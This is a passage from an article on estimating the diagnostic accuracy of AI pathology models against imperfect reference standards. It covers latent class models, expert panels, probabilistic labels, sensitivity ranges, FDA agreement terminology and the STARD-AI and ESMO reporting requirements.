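A latent class model estimates the accuracy of all the tests at once without assuming that any of them is correct. It treats each patient's true status as a hidden, or latent, variable. The model needs only the number of patients with each combination of test results. Software searches for the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that best reproduce those numbers.

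The data can determine prevalence and test accuracy only if they supply at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Two yes-or-no tests give four combinations of results, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply three independent numbers. There are five unknowns (the prevalence, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test), so many different answers fit equally well.

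A second group of patients gives three more numbers. If each test is as accurate in the second group as in the first, the only new unknown is the second group's prevalence.

| Data | Independent numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Three tests, two populations | 14 | 8 |

With two tests and two populations, the six equations can be solved if prevalence differs between the populations. A second solution swaps "stable" and "unstable", but it can be ignored because it makes both tests worse than chance. An investigator could, for instance, apply an AI model and IHC to early and metastatic colorectal cancers. But the assumption that each test is equally accurate in both populations may be wrong. EAGLE's AUROC, for example, was 0.90 on primary lung tumours and 0.75 on metastases.

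The six numbers are enough only if the tests' errors are also independent. Shared errors add two unknowns, one for unstable and one for stable tumours. If investigators leave these out, the calculation treats every agreement between the tests as evidence that both are right. The next table shows the resulting estimates for the earlier examples, assuming that the overlap in errors is the same in both populations.

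| Errors | True sensitivity and specificity: model; reference | Latent class estimate: model; reference |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90%, 90%; 94%, 98% | 90%, 90%; 94%, 98% |
| Partly shared | 90%, 90%; 94%, 98% | 93%, 91%; 97%, 99% |
| Identical | 94%, 98%; 94%, 98% | 100%, 100%; 100%, 100% |

In all three rows, the estimates reproduce the data exactly, so nothing in the fit warns the investigator that two of them are wrong.

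With more tests, investigators have enough information to estimate a few shared errors, but they must still decide which tests share them. For example, given IHC, PCR, NGS and an AI model, one team might assume that PCR and NGS share errors because both fail in samples with few tumour cells, while another might assume that the AI model shares errors with all three. The FDA warns that different statistical models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates of accuracy. A Bayesian model can supply the missing information through prior beliefs about each test, but the estimates then depend partly on those beliefs.

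### Expert panels

Another approach is to give several experts all the available evidence and let them decide each patient's status. Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues (2025) simulated how well this works in *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels*. Each simulated patient had a known true status and results from four imperfect tests. Simulated experts used those results to estimate the probability of disease, and their estimates varied somewhat. The panel combined the probabilities and applied a cut-off to reach a yes-or-no label. The team used these labels to evaluate a new test with a true sensitivity of 80%, in 1,944 scenarios repeated 1,000 times each.

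| Scenarios | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of patients have the condition | 48.5% to 73.3% | 65.5% to 68.7% |
| 50% have it | 63.3% to 76.7% | 56.1% to 68.7% |
| Panel's four tests are 70% sensitive and specific | 48.5% to 73.4% | 56.1% to 67.0% |
| Panel's four tests are 80% sensitive and specific | 60.1% to 77.4% | 62.9% to 69.1% |

The new test's true specificity was 70% according to the paper's abstract and 80% according to its methods section. Every range in the table is below both values.

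Better tests reduced the bias, but larger panels did not help. The average squared error in sensitivity was 0.007, equivalent to about eight percentage points, whether there were two, three or ten experts and whether there were 100, 360 or 1,000 patients. All the experts saw the same four results for each patient, so misleading results were likely to mislead the whole panel.

The average error in sensitivity also depended on the cut-off. It was about 12 points when the panel labelled a patient positive at a probability of 20%, but four or five points when it required 80%. A low cut-off admits more false positives, as the "either positive" rule does. Having one overconfident expert on the panel reduced the average error slightly but raised the largest error from about 18 points to 26.

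The panel's tests were weaker than IHC or PCR for mismatch repair, so the size of the bias does not apply to mismatch repair testing. The result about panel size should still apply, at least where every pathologist reads the same stained slide. A better stain or a different kind of test would probably improve the labels more than adding readers would.

### Probabilistic labels

Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Dichotomization of the reference standard*, argue that making a panel answer yes or no hides its uncertainty and can bias accuracy estimates. The alternative is to use the panel's probability as the label, such as a 70% chance that a tumour is unstable.

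Using these probabilities as weights, with that tumour counting as 0.7 of an unstable tumour and 0.3 of a stable one, can badly underestimate a good model's accuracy. Suppose 100 tumours each have a 50% probability of being unstable, and 50 of them truly are. A perfect model flags those 50. But each of the 100 tumours counts as half an unstable tumour, so the model is counted as finding 25 out of a total of 50, a sensitivity of 50%.

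A better calculation groups tumours by their probability, *w*. If the model's errors are independent of the panel's evidence, then in each group:

share flagged = *w* × sensitivity + (1 − *w*) × (1 − specificity)

Investigators can fit this line across the groups to estimate sensitivity and specificity. The formula correctly predicts that the perfect model will flag half of the 100 tumours. The method fails if the panel's probabilities are wrong, for instance from overconfidence, or if the panel and the model make errors on the same tumours.

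A simpler option is to report results separately for cases with clear and doubtful labels. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for 500 chest X-rays labelled by the majority vote of five radiologists. They scored three other radiologists and several general-purpose AI models against those labels. The three radiologists' accuracy was about 95% where the five voters had agreed almost completely, but 63% where they had split three to two. If experts choose the majority answer 60% of the time, another expert's expected accuracy is also 60%, however skilled that expert is.

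Doubtful labels also hid differences between radiologists and models, so an average over all images would have obscured the models' weakness on the clearest ones. For medical devices visible on the X-ray, such as tubes, the radiologists had an F1 of 0.98 on the clearest images, more than 22 points higher than two of the models. On images with split votes, the radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72, while the models scored about 0.76.

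Splitting the results keeps difficult cases visible, but it requires several independent readings of each case. A dataset with only one pathologist's reading per slide cannot show which labels are doubtful.

### Agreement with a future reader

*Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, by Hammed Olayinka of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, estimates how often a fixed AI model would agree with another qualified reader like those in the study, rather than estimating the truth.

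The data cover 1,144 possible cell nuclei on five breast cancer slides. Five readers marked nuclei first without help and later with suggestions from an algorithm. A separate model, HoVer-Net, made one yes-or-no decision about each possible nucleus. Its agreement with the readers was 54.7% both with and without the suggestions.

Although the average was stable, 1,018 (19.6%) of the 5,188 reader-nucleus pairs with a result in both conditions switched between agreeing and disagreeing with HoVer-Net. The switches nearly cancelled out, with 515 in one direction and 503 in the other. The average also combined very different rates, since readers without suggestions agreed with 86.9% of HoVer-Net's positive decisions but only 19.1% of its negative ones.

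Olayinka then estimated agreement with a future reader under different assumptions. A model of the readers alone gave about 53%, and one that assumed some nuclei are easier for both readers and AI to detect gave about 58%. Estimates ranged from 42% to 65% without suggestions and from 41% to 64% with them across the main checks, which included leaving out one slide at a time and varying how strongly HoVer-Net's decisions were linked to the readers'. The estimated difference between the two conditions was at most about one percentage point in either direction.

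Olayinka tested eight kinds of wrong assumption on 800 simulated datasets. The difference was more stable because most wrong assumptions shifted both figures together. The exception was a link between AI and readers that was stronger in one condition than in the other. It made the estimated difference wrong by more than two points, and the 95% intervals never contained the true value.

*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports that when two tests were scored against the same imperfect reference, the bias in the difference between their sensitivities or specificities was usually limited, but it was strong when only one test shared the reference's errors. Such strong bias could arise if investigators used test labels from one laboratory to compare a model trained on that laboratory's labels with a model trained elsewhere.

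With only five slides and five readers, the breast study provides little evidence about other patients or pathologists. All readers worked without suggestions first, so the study cannot separate the effect of suggestions from that of experience. It is mainly useful for showing how much an estimate can depend on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data.

### When to report a range

The FDA recommends that companies using latent class or Bayesian models report results for a variety of models and assumptions. Studies that use a simple correction should also report results under a range of assumptions. A single corrected figure makes sense when a study has measured the reference's error rates in similar patients, there is good reason to think the AI model does not make the same errors, and the result barely changes when those rates are varied within their margins of error. AI studies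 of tumour slides will rarely meet all three conditions.

The next table uses the model from the 15% example, which had a measured sensitivity of 87%. Its columns allow for shared errors by assuming that the model and the reference call the same tumours unstable more often than they would if their errors were independent.

| Assumed specificity of the reference | No shared errors | 5 extra joint positives per 1,000 | 10 extra joint positives per 1,000 |
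|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 88% | 84% |
| 98% | 96% | 92% | 89% |
| 97% | Impossible (102%) | 98% | 94% |

The model's sensitivity is probably between 84% and 98%, before allowing for chance variation in the sample. It would meet a hospital's requirement of at least 80% under every assumption in the table, but the study does not establish whether it would meet a requirement of 95%. The table shows that better information about the reference's specificity and shared errors would help settle this more than additional patients would.

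A range is useful only if its limits are justified. For mismatch repair, investigators could take them from central retesting or from a sample of their own cohort tested twice. They should also publish the original two-by-two table so that others can try different limits.

### Agreement or accuracy

The FDA's 2007 guidance, which the agency still lists as final, reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard. For any other comparison test, it recommends "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". The arithmetic is the same, but the names do not imply that the comparison test is right. The guidance also rules out predictive values in that case, because nobody knows the patients' true status.

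Positive agreement depends on which test is used as the comparator. At Semmelweis, PCR was positive in 41% of IHC-positive cases, but IHC was positive in 92% of PCR-positive cases. The FDA therefore asks companies to state how they calculated each agreement figure. It also advises against using overall agreement or kappa alone, since either can look good when positive or negative agreement is very low.

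The objection to reporting "agreement" is that it does not show doctors whether a test finds the disease. A reference standard also does not have to be perfect. The FDA defers to opinion and practice in the medical, laboratory and regulatory community on which available method is best, and advises companies to consult the agency if that method is wrong in more than a negligible share of patients.

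IHC and PCR both guide treatment for mismatch repair deficiency, so a study can reasonably call either one a reference standard. It should name the test beside the result, as in "sensitivity against four-protein IHC". If a model is compared with a single pathologist's HER2 score, "agreement" is a better word for the result, because another pathologist might well score the same slide differently. In both cases, readers also need an estimate of how often the reference label is wrong.

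The guidance also warns against dropping results that are neither positive nor negative. It suggests calculating performance twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative. Suppose a model agrees with 93% of positive labels when it gives an answer, but gives none for 13% of the positive cases. Its positive agreement is then 94% if the missing answers count as positive and 81% if they count as negative. PANProfiler returned "Indeterminate" for 13% of slides, so this choice could affect its reported accuracy.

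The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, and it predates modern AI pathology. The FDA plans to issue final guidance on AI-enabled device software, but has put it on its lower-priority "B-list" of planned documents.

### What the reporting rules ask about labels

STARD-AI extends the STARD 2015 checklist to studies of AI. More than 240 people helped choose its contents (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). Of its 40 items, 14 are new and four are revised, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that maps them.

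*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* asks investigators to report:

- who labelled the data, with their experience, and whether they did so during normal care or afterwards
- the reference standard in enough detail to repeat it, and why they chose it
- its cut-offs, and whether they set these in advance
- whether the people assessing the reference standard knew the model's results
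- how they handled unclear and missing results

Investigators who followed this list would report whether their labels came from IHC or PCR, how many proteins the laboratory stained for, and how it classified patchy loss and MSI-L. No item specifically covers how often the reference test is wrong or whether anyone repeated it. Investigators can mention label errors under limitations, but they can complete the checklist without estimating them.

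The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) goes further by setting requirements for clinical use. *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)* (Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues, 2025) reports the consensus of 37 experts, who consider three things essential: a clear ground truth, performance, and evidence that results hold in other settings. ESMO Daily Reporter's *The first ESMO guidance for AI-based biomarkers* adds that developers must report the ground truth transparently.

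The requirements depend on what the model does. Class A models measure an established marker from the same material a person would use, such as HER2 on a stained slide. Developers must compare these models with at least two experts who see neither the model's results nor each other's. Class B models predict a known marker from different material, as MSIntuit and EAGLE do from H&E slides, and developers must compare them with a gold-standard test. Class C models predict a patient's outcome or response to treatment directly.

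To replace a molecular test, a class B model needs error rates "comparable to or better than" the variation between standard molecular assays. This is sensible because a model should not have to agree with a laboratory test more closely than another laboratory test would. But the rule is hard to apply without a stated benchmark, because published disagreement between IHC and DNA tests for mismatch repair ranges from well under 1% to 19.3%, and a developer could choose a figure that almost any model would meet. A fair test would run two standard assays on the same tumours as the model and compare all three.

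Even then, 28.6% of the experts would want a confirmatory test before treatment. At least for the next year or two, the panel also requires evidence from patients' outcomes for a model that replaces the standard test.

Aldea and colleagues say that the gold-standard method should always confirm a model's negative prediction unless the model has proved at least as good as that method. A rule-out tool that needs this confirmation saves no tests. EAGLE avoids the problem because every patient still has sequencing.

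None of these documents sets a maximum error rate for the labels themselves, and no published review appears to count how often AI studies report their labelling method or its errors. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) surveyed how diagnostic studies in general describe their panels and what they leave out. Aldea and colleagues cite a finding that more than 40% of FDA-approved AI devices lacked clinical validation data in 2024, but that figure measures whether the data existed, not the quality of the labels.
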